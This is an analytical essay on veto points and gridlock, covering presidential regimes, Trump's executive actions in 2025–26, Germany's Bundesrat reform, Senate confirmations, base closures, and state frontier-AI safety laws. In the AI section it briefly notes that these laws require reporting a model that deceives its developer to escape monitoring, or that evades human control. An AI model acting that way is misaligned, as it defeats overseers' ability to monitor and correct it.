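Presidential democracies fail more often than parliamentary ones. In *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy*, José Antonio Cheibub examined every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002. Each year, a parliamentary democracy had a 1.7 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship, which implies an expected life of 58 years. A presidential democracy had a 4.2 percent chance, which implies an expected life of 24 years.

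Deadlock doesn't seem to make presidential regimes more likely to end. Cheibub (1999), in *Divided Government, Deadlock and the Survival of Presidents and Presidential Regimes*, tested Linz's argument that it does on presidential and mixed systems between 1946 and 1996. He counted a country as deadlocked if the opposition could pass bills, the president could veto them and the opposition lacked the votes to override. With a single chamber and a two-thirds override rule, this happens when the president's party holds more than a third of the seats but no more than half. In an average year, one in 23 regimes without deadlock ended, compared with one in 28 with it. This small difference is in the opposite direction from what Linz predicted, and it was not statistically significant.

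The number of parties mattered more, but adding parties, and so potential vetoes, did not always make regimes more fragile. Regimes were most fragile with between 3.5 and 5 "effective" parties, a count that gives small parties less weight. Those with more than five had an expected life of 95 years, compared with 21 for the rest. Cheibub suspects the real danger is having three blocs of similar strength, because the bloc left out of a deal can always break it up by making one of the others a better offer.

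His measure records how many seats each side held, so it doesn't distinguish a president who bargained successfully with the opposition from one who got nothing passed. It is also unreliable if parties are undisciplined. Only 42 regimes ended in those 50 years, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Cheibub argues that history fully explains why presidential democracies have not lasted as long as parliamentary ones. Democracies that replace military dictatorships are fragile whatever their constitution, and presidential democracies have followed military rule more often. But Cheibub and Limongi had earlier reported that presidential democracies broke down sooner even among countries with the same kind of dictatorship in their past. So history probably explains much of the gap, but it is less certain that it explains all of it.

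In *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart largely agreed with Linz but thought much depends on the kind of presidential system. According to Cheibub, Shugart and John Carey expected in *Presidents and Assemblies* (1992) that breakdowns would be more common where the constitution gives the president strong lawmaking powers, because a president who can impose a policy has less reason to negotiate. If they are right, giving a president more power to break a deadlock could make the conflict worse.

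### What presidents do when Congress opposes them

A president can bypass Congress without ending democracy. The best-known way is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies about how to carry out the law. Most studies of the years since 1945 have found either fewer orders when the other party controls Congress or no clear effect, though journalists often assume that presidents issue more.

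In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) found that divided government was associated with 55 percent more executive orders a year before 1945, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 on. They counted non-ceremonial orders from 1905 to 2013 and controlled for war, inflation, the size of government and differences between presidents.

Bolton and Thrower attribute the reversal to the growth of Congress's resources. In 1914 the committees of both chambers employed little more than 300 people, and Congress sometimes borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to supervise. Today the committees have over 3,000 staff. A well-staffed Congress can write detailed laws that leave a hostile president little discretion, and it can investigate how he uses it. In their summary for LSE (2015), they report that divided government reduced the number of orders only when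 Congress spent enough on itself.

The early estimate is less reliable than it looks because different parties shared power in only about six of the 40 years before 1945, under Presidents Taft, Wilson and Hoover. The later effect is small, and it is no longer statistically significant if the second period begins in 1946 instead of 1945.

A bigger problem is that presidents have other ways to give orders. Kaufman and Rogowski collected 33,921 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020 for *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*. These include memoranda, which the law doesn't require presidents to publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. President Obama's program to protect immigrants who had arrived as children, for example, was set up through a memorandum from the Department of Homeland Security.

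Executive orders and proclamations, the most visible kinds of directives, made up 67 percent of all directives under unified government and 52 percent under divided government. The gap shrinks to between four and seven percentage points when Kaufman and Rogowski consider only important directives and account for differences between presidents and, in most versions of the analysis, between policy areas. But they also find that presidents issue more directives in total under divided government.

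Both findings about the postwar years can be true. Suppose a president issues 100 directives under unified government, 67 of them visible. If a hostile Congress makes him cut the visible ones to 60, and those are now 52 percent of his total, he issues about 115 directives. A researcher who counted only executive orders would see restraint even though unilateral action had increased. Kaufman and Rogowski caution that their study can't show that divided government causes the change.

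### How gridlock protects an order

Gridlock may protect presidents who act alone more than it motivates them to do so. In the political scientist William Howell's theory, the president moves first, and Congress then has to pass a law to undo what he did. The president can veto that law, so he needs only a third of one chamber on his side.

Krehbiel's line of 100 senators shows how far this lets a president move policy. With one senator at each position and the president on the far left, policies from 34 to 60 are stuck. The president can move a policy from 60 to 34 by order, and Congress won't move it back, because an override needs the vote of the 34th senator, who now has exactly the policy he wants. Polarization also lets the president change more by order. If half the senators are at 20 and half at 80, he can move a policy from 80 to 20.

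This assumes that the president has legal authority over the whole range, so courts matter a great deal in practice. The argument fits the finding in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (Barber, Bolton and Thrower, 2019) that executives are freer to act alone when polarization is high and majorities are thin. In Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019), Thrower said that presidents and governors have an incentive to get around hostile legislatures, but whether they act on it depends on the legislature's capacity to retaliate.

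A president can declare a national emergency in an afternoon, but Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end one. A 1976 law had let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't undo executive decisions that way.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Local 10's *THE LIST* (2025) counts 225 executive orders in Trump's first year back in office, citing the Federal Register. The orders' official numbers, 14147 to 14371, match that total. Some press counts stop at 221, the total before the last four orders in December. Trump issued 220 in his entire first term. A count is a poor measure of importance, though. The last order, for example, only closed federal offices around Christmas.

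Republicans controlled both houses of Congress that year, so divided government can't explain the surge. Gridlock still might explain it, because most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans held only 53 seats.

| Action | First check to act | How soon | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on federal grants, January 2025 | a federal judge | one day | The White House withdrew the memo, but another judge found that some money was still frozen |
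| Closure of the foreign aid agency USAID, from February 2025 | a federal judge | within a week | He lifted his order two weeks later, and the agency closed in July |
| Order against the law firm Perkins Coie, March 2025 | a federal judge | six days | The firm won in the trial court |
| Withholding of foreign aid money, August 2025 | a federal judge | within a week | The Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion |
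| Emergency tariffs, from February 2025 | the federal trade court | almost four months | Collection continued during appeals, until the Supreme Court ruled a year after the first tariffs began |

Courts acted first in every case, usually quickly, but a court acts only if someone sues. Three other law firms that Trump targeted also sued and won in the trial courts, while nine firms made agreements with him, promising about $940 million in free legal work.

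The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Trump created by executive order on his first day, led the dismantling of USAID. In March 2025 a second judge found that DOGE and Elon Musk, the businessman who directed its work, had probably violated the Constitution, because Congress had established USAID by law. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later. By then the administration had canceled most of USAID's programs. No court closed DOGE, but the director of the government's personnel office said in November 2025 that it no longer existed as a central unit.

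Withholding money that Congress has appropriated is called impoundment. After President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. It lets a president hold money back for 45 days while Congress considers canceling it, and requires him to release it if Congress doesn't agree. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, knowing that much of the money would expire on September 30, before the 45 days were up. A judge ordered the administration to spend it. The Supreme Court suspended that order on September 26, and the money expired four days later. The Court ruled as it did partly because it thought the 1974 act probably bars private groups from suing.

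The act lets the head of the Government Accountability Office sue on Congress's behalf. The office found several violations in 2025 but did not sue. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the August maneuver a clear violation of the law, but Congress did not stop it.

The tariffs rested on a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports in an emergency. The trade court ruled against them in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed in August. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law doesn't authorize any tariffs. The administration stopped collecting the tariffs within days. But on the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new 10 percent tariff under another law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them.

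### Why did Congress not stop him?

Fukuyama now argues that excessive procedure drove voters to a strongman. On that view, Trump would have acted alone mainly where Congress was stuck. The closure of USAID fits, since abolishing an agency by law would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. The other large cases fit poorly. Tariffs are taxes, so Republicans could have tried to include them in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which needed only a simple majority. Foreign aid fits worst. In July 2025 Congress used a procedure exempt from the filibuster to cancel about $9 billion in spending at Trump's request. A month later he withheld another $4.9 billion without waiting for a vote, although the same procedure was available.

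Fukuyama's claim could still be true of the election, even if the checks Trump then ignored had not delayed anything. The evidence on public opinion is mixed. *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict* cites Howell's argument that presidents suffer badly politically if they seem not to act, but it also cites surveys in which the public viewed unilateral power negatively. Many voters in 2024 were worried about prices and immigration, so frustration with procedure was at most one of several reasons.

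Fukuyama may be right about the voters, but in his 2013 essay he warned against trying to fix gridlock by giving the president more power.

The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes offer a different explanation in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). Madison expected members of Congress to defend its power against the president. Levinson and Pildes argue that politicians compete mainly as members of parties, so Congress checks a president of the other party and tends to support one of its own. They would expect a Republican Congress to tolerate a Republican president's use of its powers over taxes and spending, and it mostly has. In October 2025, four Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate's 51–47 vote to end the emergency behind most of the tariffs, but House Republican leaders had already adopted a rule that prevented a vote there.

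Party explains the courts' decisions less well. Trump had appointed two of the six justices who rejected the tariffs. On the panel published by The UnPopulist, Serwer said that the administration had lost many cases in the lower courts, even before judges Trump had appointed. Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone* notes that courts had also overruled key policies that President Biden made on his own. But on the Supreme Court's foreign aid order, the justices split exactly by the party of the president who had appointed them.

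A third possibility is that the checks largely worked, but late. If so, courts should eventually stop unlawful actions, officials should obey, and the lasting damage should depend on what a ruling can still reverse. The tariffs nearly fit this explanation. A court can order refunds for the importers who paid them for a year, but not for customers who paid higher prices. USAID does not fit, because a ruling can't easily rebuild an agency that has lost its staff and programs. Dan Barrett, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut, said in UConn's *Trump uses executive orders to expand power* (2026) that a judge might not strike down an order until people have felt its effects. Müller, a Princeton political theorist on the same panel as Serwer, thinks Trump relies on this delay. He described the method as doing something illegal, creating facts on the ground and seeing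 what happens.

The cases therefore support Levinson and Pildes's account of Congress and, for some of the courts' work, the third explanation. They give little support to the idea that gridlock made Trump act alone, since he often could have gone through Congress but didn't. Congress's inaction did protect his orders from repeal, but that protection depended as much on party loyalty as on the number of vetoes.

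The explanations lead to different expectations from January 2027, when the United States will be deadlocked by Cheibub's definition because Democrats will control both chambers without the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If Levinson and Pildes are right, Congress should quickly start investigating impoundments and defending its control of spending. If the postwar pattern holds, Trump should sign somewhat fewer executive orders and issue more memoranda, so any test will have to count both.

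## What happened where veto points were removed?

In 2006 Germany weakened one of its strongest vetoes. The upper house of its parliament, the Bundesrat, consists of members of the sixteen state governments. Some federal laws, called consent laws, fail if the Bundesrat refuses to agree (Bundesrat, *Consent bills*). It can only object to other laws, and the lower house, the Bundestag, can overrule its objections. Before the reform, more than half of federal laws needed consent, including the most important ones in every major policy field, according to Burkhart (2009).

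The states carry out most federal laws, and any law that told them how to do so required the Bundesrat's consent. This was the most common reason a law needed consent. Since a reform in 2006, the federal government has been able to prescribe a procedure without consent if it lets the states depart from it, but it still needs consent to impose one procedure everywhere. The reform also gave the Bundesrat a new veto over laws that make states provide benefits or services at their own expense.

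The reform changed the constitution, so it needed a two-thirds majority in the Bundesrat itself. In return for giving up part of their veto, the states gained the sole right to legislate on sixteen subjects, including prisons, shop hours and the pay of their own officials.

### Fewer vetoes in Germany

The Bundestag's research service predicted that the reform would halve the share of consent laws, to about 25 percent. The Bundestag's *Statistik zur Gesetzgebung* (2026) shows a smaller drop.

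| Parliamentary term | Laws needing consent | Times the Bundesrat refused consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 57% | 21 |
| 1994–98 | 59% | 20 |
| 1998–2002 | 55% | 19 |
| 2002–05 | 51% | 21 |
| 2005–09 (reform took effect in 2006) | 42% | 1 |
| 2009–13 | 38% | 12 |
| 2013–17 | 36% | 2 |
| 2017–21 | 38% | 4 |
| 2021–25 | 35% | 7 |

The prediction assumed that the federal government would always let the states depart from its procedures, but it required uniform ones in about a tenth of its laws. *The effects of federalism reform on the legislative process in Germany* (Stecker 2016) examined all federal laws since 1978 and found that the reform reduced the threat of a veto by around 17 percent overall, but hardly changed it for tax laws, where it remained at around 65 percent.

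Many of the laws that no longer needed the Bundesrat's consent would have received it anyway. Zohlnhöfer (2009), in *Der Politikverflechtungsfalle entwischt*, looked at the 22 laws that, by the government's count, no longer needed consent in the first year. The Bundesrat sent none of them to the committee that mediates between the two houses. The established parties agreed on 13 of the 22, and the Bundestag passed six without a debate.

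To see how the reform might affect more controversial laws, Zohlnhöfer applied the new rules to the main laws of Gerhard Schröder's government, which held office from 1998 to 2005 and usually lacked a majority in the Bundesrat. Of the 64 important laws that the federal level could still have passed, 32 had needed the Bundesrat's consent, and 24 would have needed it under the new rules. All four health reforms on the list could have passed without consent, but none of the eight financial laws could have. He thinks at least six laws would have been closer to what the government wanted. The reform therefore gave governments more freedom, though mostly outside taxation.

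### Did German lawmaking become faster or more coherent?

German lawmaking sped up mainly before the reform. Karow and Bukow (2016), in *Demokratie unter Zeitdruck*, calculated that a law took an average of 224 days to pass in the 1994–98 term, 173 in the next, 159 in the last term before the reform and 157 in 2009–13. Most of the time was saved in the Bundestag's own deliberations, especially in committee, which sped up around the time parliament moved from Bonn to Berlin.

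The Bundesrat's veto had not caused much delay in the first place. In 2002–05, when the opposition used the Bundesrat heavily, laws that needed its consent took 168 days on average and other laws took 158, according to Reutter's *Struktur und Dauer der Gesetzgebungsverfahren des Bundes*. The veto also blocked few laws outright. Of the 2,032 laws that the Bundestag passed between 1990 and 2005, 47 went to mediation and never took effect. These figures leave out concessions that governments made in advance to avoid a fight, and bills they never introduced.

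The evidence gives less support to the claim that vetoes make policy incoherent. Schröder's pension reforms and much of his labor legislation were inconsistent even though the Bundesrat could not veto them. The Bundesrat sometimes pushed reform further than the government had intended. Schröder wanted to cut the top rate of income tax to 45 percent, and the Bundesrat got him to cut it to 42. His government also got around the veto by splitting bills so that only the less important part needed the Bundesrat's consent, and it won over some states with money for unrelated purposes. Zohlnhöfer puts more of the blame on Germany's frequent state elections. A government is nearly always campaigning somewhere, which makes unpopular reforms risky regardless of who has a veto.

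German scholars have mostly been skeptical of the reform, as von Blumenthal and Bröchler noted when introducing a book of studies on it. But the share of consent laws fell by almost 20 percentage points, a substantial drop that lasted through four later governments. The disappointment came from expecting fewer vetoes to produce better laws as well.

### Confirming nominees in the US Senate

The Senate has to approve judges, ambassadors and more than a thousand other federal officials. In November 2013 its Democratic majority lowered the threshold for ending debate on nominees from 60 votes to a simple majority, except for Supreme Court nominees. Republicans removed that exception in April 2017.

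According to the gridlock interval model, removing the 60-vote requirement should help a president whose party controls the Senate with fewer than 60 seats, but not one who faces an opposition majority. President Obama experienced both. The Senate confirmed 89 district and appeals court judges in 2014, about twice as many as in 2013. After Republicans took control, it confirmed only 20 in the next two years. Republicans also refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, Obama's last nominee to the Supreme Court.

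Trump appointed 234 federal judges in his first term and Biden appointed 235 in his, and each president's party controlled the Senate throughout. Obama had appointed about 175 in his first term under the old rule. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the rule change for Trump, who inherited over 100 vacancies because the Senate had confirmed so few of Obama's nominees.

The rule change had much less effect on speed. The minority could no longer defeat a nominee, but it could still demand a separate vote to end debate and up to 30 more hours of discussion for each one. At 30 hours each, 100 nominees would take up 125 days of round-the-clock Senate sessions. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management, found that confirmation took about twice as long in Trump's first term as under Ronald Reagan. In 2019 Republicans cut the 30 hours to two for district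 judges and most executive posts.

Democrats responded to Trump's second term by demanding a recorded vote on nearly every nominee, including minor ones whom earlier Senates would have approved together without a vote. In September 2025 Republicans changed the rules again so that the Senate could confirm many executive nominees in a single vote, though not judges or cabinet members. The Senate confirmed 48 people in the first such vote and 107 in the second. By the Republican leaders' count, it confirmed 417 civilian nominees in 2025, compared with 365 in Biden's first year.

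Votes on Supreme Court nominees have become more partisan. The four justices confirmed since the Senate ended the filibuster for these nominees in 2017 received between 50 and 54 votes, whereas Obama's two received 68 and 63. A president who needs no votes from the other party has less reason to choose someone it can accept. But the trend began before the rule changed. Samuel Alito got only 58 votes in 2006, and polarization would probably have continued under the old rule. Close votes also reflect senators' opinions of a nominee, which aren't a reliable measure of how extreme the nominee is.

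Senators kept one practical veto over district judges. By custom, the Judiciary Committee does not act on a nominee opposed by a senator from the nominee's home state. In 2018 the committee stopped applying this custom to appeals court nominees.

The rule changes removed the minority's veto but not the majority's. For example, a president facing 56 opposition senators would need at least six of their votes to confirm a nominee, even with the support of every other senator and the vice president.

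### Closing military bases

In the 1980s, almost everyone in Congress could agree that the United States had too many military bases, but each member wanted to keep those in their own district or state. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the environmental effects before closing a large base. This gave local members enough time to stop a closure, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

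Congress got around its own members with a commission, first in 1988 and then under a 1990 law that worked as follows:

1. The secretary of defense proposes a list of closures, using published criteria.
2. An independent commission holds hearings and may change the list.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list and may send it back once.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the whole list within 45 days.

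A member of Congress could no longer save a military base by trading favors with a few colleagues. He had to persuade majorities in both chambers to reject the whole list of closures, including those that made their own bases safer, and the president could veto the resolution. If a list closes bases in 30 of 435 House districts, the other 405 members have little reason to reopen it. In 2005 the House voted 324–85 to let the list stand.

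The four rounds from 1988 to 1995 closed 97 major bases, and the 2005 round closed another 24. The Pentagon puts the savings from all five at about $12 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office considers the savings real but the estimates imprecise.

The last round was much less successful than the others. It cost $35 billion to carry out instead of the expected $21 billion. The commission had estimated net savings of about $36 billion over 20 years, but in 2012 the Government Accountability Office put them at about $10 billion. The Pentagon had used the round largely to move and reorganize units, which saves less than closing bases. Bundling can therefore get weak proposals approved along with strong ones.

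Local communities kept some influence. In 2005 the commission removed the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the Portsmouth naval shipyard from the closure list after hearing the communities' case. But the communities had to argue from military value and cost instead of relying on a well-placed member of Congress.

The method also depends on Congress agreeing to it beforehand, which was easier when nobody knew which bases would be on the list. Since 2005 Congress has refused the Pentagon's requests for another round, even though the Pentagon estimated in 2017 that 19 percent of its base capacity was unnecessary.

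### Does procedure make government legitimate?

Many practical vetoes in the United States come from the procedures that agencies must follow before they act. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley challenged lawyers' common arguments that strict procedures make the decisions of unelected officials legitimate and stop industries from capturing agencies.

Bagley answers the first defense by arguing that people also judge a government by whether it is capable, prompt and fair. An agency that takes eight years to issue a safety rule may lose public trust however carefully it consulted. He answers the second by pointing out that procedures favor whoever can afford to use them. Anyone may comment on a draft rule or challenge it in court, but a chemical company is much better able to do so than the people who live near its plant. He accepts that some procedure is useful, but he wants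 lawyers to treat each requirement as a trade-off and courts to stop throwing out whole rules because of minor errors.

The law professor Edward Stiglitz makes the opposing case in *The Reasoning State* (2022). He argues that the public can't easily tell whether officials acted for good reasons or to please an ally. Requiring officials to publish evidence, answer objections and defend their decisions before a judge makes their stated reasons more believable. On this view, an agency with weaker procedures could lose some of the trust that Bagley hopes it will gain by acting faster.

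Recent cases give Stiglitz some support. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason was contrived. In 2020 it stopped the administration from ending Obama's program for immigrants who had arrived as children, because the administration had not properly considered the consequences. In both cases, the same kind of judicial review that slows new pollution rules protected people from hasty decisions.

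It is also uncertain how much procedure slows agencies down. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied decades of federal rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little sign of serious or widespread delay. Richard Pierce replied that the worst effects fall on important, controversial rules and on those that agencies never attempt. A study of finished rules can't detect the ones never attempted, just as the time German laws took to pass doesn't reveal the bills that governments abandoned.

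Bagley's argument is strongest for requirements that add work without giving anyone new information. It is weaker when an official has something to hide, and a general rule has to cover both situations.

### Comparing the designs

Teles wanted fewer chances to hold up a bill, but reformers can weaken a veto without abolishing it.

| Design | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the veto | simple majority for Senate nominees | the minority's power to insist on a compromise |
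| Limit its time | two hours of debate on a district judge | time to discover a problem |
| Bundle decisions | military base closures | the chance to reject one bad item |
| Review afterward | court rulings on tariffs already in force | protection from harm that nobody can undo |

Removing a veto most predictably changes who decides, but it helps every later majority as well as the one that removed it. In 2013, Democrats changed a rule to make it easier for Obama to appoint judges, and Trump later benefited from the same change for four years. A party considering such a change should ask whether it would still want the new rule when in opposition.

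A time limit lets opponents be heard but stops them from winning by delay, which is why deadlines are popular in proposals to reform environmental permitting. Deadlines can also lead to rushed decisions. In 1992 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more money for reviewing new drugs in return for meeting deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Agency officials disputed the finding. If it is right, a deadline works best when the reviewer also has enough staff to meet it.

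Bundling suits decisions that spread a benefit widely but concentrate the losses in a few places. It works less well when the items are largely unrelated, such as 107 nominees for different jobs. A senator who objects to three of them has to accept all 107 or reject 104 people he considers qualified. The base closure commission reduced this problem by examining each base before the final vote, while the Senate relies on its committees to examine each nominee.

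Whether to review an action before or after it happens depends on how much of the harm is permanent. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 projects a year, 50 of them harmful, and advance review causes delays that cost $1 million per project, or $1 billion in total. If a later review would catch the same 50 projects, it is cheaper as long as the harm that can't be repaired averages less than $20 million per harmful project. The permanent harm from a badly designed form or a wrongly denied payment is easily below that amount, but the harm from destroying a wetland or closing USAID may not be.

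Later review also depends on someone having the right to complain and enough money to sue. Otherwise, harmful projects go ahead. An agency could reduce that risk by inspecting a random sample of projects itself and requiring developers to set aside money for repairs in advance.

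## Is American AI regulation becoming a kludgeocracy?

By December 2026 three states had laws on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, and Congress had passed none. Illinois enacted the third in July. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Teles's theory suggests that a deadlocked system will produce overlapping rules that work indirectly, hide their costs and contain favors for people who could have blocked them. So far the state laws on frontier models only partly fit that description, and federal policy has been clumsier.

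### One developer, four sets of rules

All three states apply their full requirements to a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. If the company sells access to the model in Europe as well as the United States, it also falls under the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest duties for general-purpose models start at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

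The table compares the text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the EU's 2024 regulation.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | State duties compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
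| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, partly 2028 | August 2025 | staggered |
| Publish a safety framework | yes | yes | from 2028 | assess and reduce risks; a voluntary code calls for a framework | duplicate |
| Publish a report with each new model | yes | yes | yes, with machine-readable summaries | keep technical documents, publish a summary of training data | duplicate |
| Send regulators a summary of risks from internal use | every three months | every three months | every three months | no fixed schedule | duplicate |
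| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | without undue delay | different deadlines |
| Report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate deadline | duplicate |
| Register | no | every two years | every year | notify the European Commission within two weeks | different schedules |
| Pay a share of the regulator's costs | no | yes | yes | no | duplicate in two states |
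| Hire an independent auditor | no | no | every year from 2028 | no annual audit | Illinois only |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | similar |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending, so the delay does little to help a company whose main obligations come from the size of its model.

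Most of the state duties duplicate one another. California requires a framework that covers ten topics, including dangerous capabilities and the protection of unreleased models from theft, and New York and Illinois list the same ten almost word for word. One framework, and one report for each new model, should therefore satisfy all three states. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and the laws add an obligation to follow them.

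The summaries of internal risks involve more repetition. On the standard schedule, the company writes four a year and sends each to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office within New York's financial regulator, and the Illinois emergency management agency. That makes 12 filings a year. If all 50 states adopted the same requirement, the company would have to make 200 filings a year for the same four summaries.

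A developer that reports an incident to everyone within 72 hours meets every deadline, so the different deadlines do not strictly conflict. But California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The developer may therefore have to report to Illinois while it is still working out what happened. All three states let it amend the report later.

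Such reports may also be rare. Under these laws, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or leads to a catastrophe. But even if no harm results, a company must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

None of the three states requires the company to get approval before releasing a model. New York and Illinois forbid it to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts rather than safety. Illinois fines a company $1,000 a day for not filing it.

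The states also avoided the private enforcement that Fukuyama criticizes in Title VII. Only a state's attorney general can sue over a breach of the main safety duties, although California lets employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger. Developers face several regulators but no new veto player, so these laws could resemble a kludgeocracy without creating a vetocracy.

### Patchwork or convergence?

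Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about how different the state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law "another unique state standard". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states use "the same core regulatory template". The statutes mostly support that view.

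New York provides the best evidence of convergence. Its legislators first passed a bill covering only models with more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts how they agreed to replace much of the text with California's during last-minute negotiations over the governor's signature. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed the first instead of amending it piece by piece. It kept a few of New York's ideas, such as the 72-hour deadline.

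Even laws that are becoming more alike can be hard to keep track of while they change. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described New York's law as having a $100 million condition and a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, although the final text had dropped the condition and set the threshold at 50. WTOP News reported the Illinois threshold for property damage as $1 million instead of $1 billion. A small company without specialist lawyers could easily make similar mistakes.

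Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard. At a debate on December 1, 2026, he said that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Those two requirements come closer to a real conflict than anything in the frontier laws.

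But his example concerns online safety, and the frontier laws require little of small businesses. A developer below $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, an audit or quarterly summaries, and a business that only uses someone else's model has no duties under these laws. Schruers has a stronger case about state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, though that count doesn't show how many apply to the same company or contradict each other.

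State legislators answer that they are filling a gap. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who took part in the same debate, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can later use. California Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois and New York largely followed it.

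The three states have about 20 percent of the American population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40 percent of the country's AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up so many customers, and moving its headquarters wouldn't free it from New York's law, which also covers models that companies deploy in the state. The strictest large state can therefore set a national rule without a vote in Congress. This gets around gridlock, but it doesn't answer Fukuyama's complaint that majorities can't govern, because people in the other 47 states had no vote on these laws.

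### Does the extra regulation add safety?

A third copy of the same risk summary probably adds little safety, though another agency may notice something the first missed. The Illinois audit adds more because it brings in an outsider. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move beyond developer-written documents and self-reported compliance.

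The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must have experience with specialists in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

The audit has two weaknesses. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, a conflict of interest that Fiefia wants Utah to address if it adopts audits. The auditor also checks compliance with the law's requirements, which leave much of the framework's content to the developer, so a company could set low standards for itself and pass. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objects instead that Illinois will make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions.

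Both problems come from the lack of agreed standards. Schruers suggested borrowing standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In 2025 California legislators proposed bills to create private organizations that certify AI models (SB 813) and a public register of AI auditors (AB 1405). Either approach might make audits more reliable, but a separate certificate or register in each state would add another layer of regulation.

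### What compliance costs

The best-known figure in the preemption debate is mostly a forecast of extra tax revenue, not a measure of compliance costs. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because he expects companies to adopt AI faster without the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the total depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA's members would also benefit from preemption.

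Europe has had a similar dispute. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost study behind that estimate, replied that the estimate wrongly assumed companies had no existing quality controls. They also had a stake, since the European Commission, which was proposing the law, had paid for the study.

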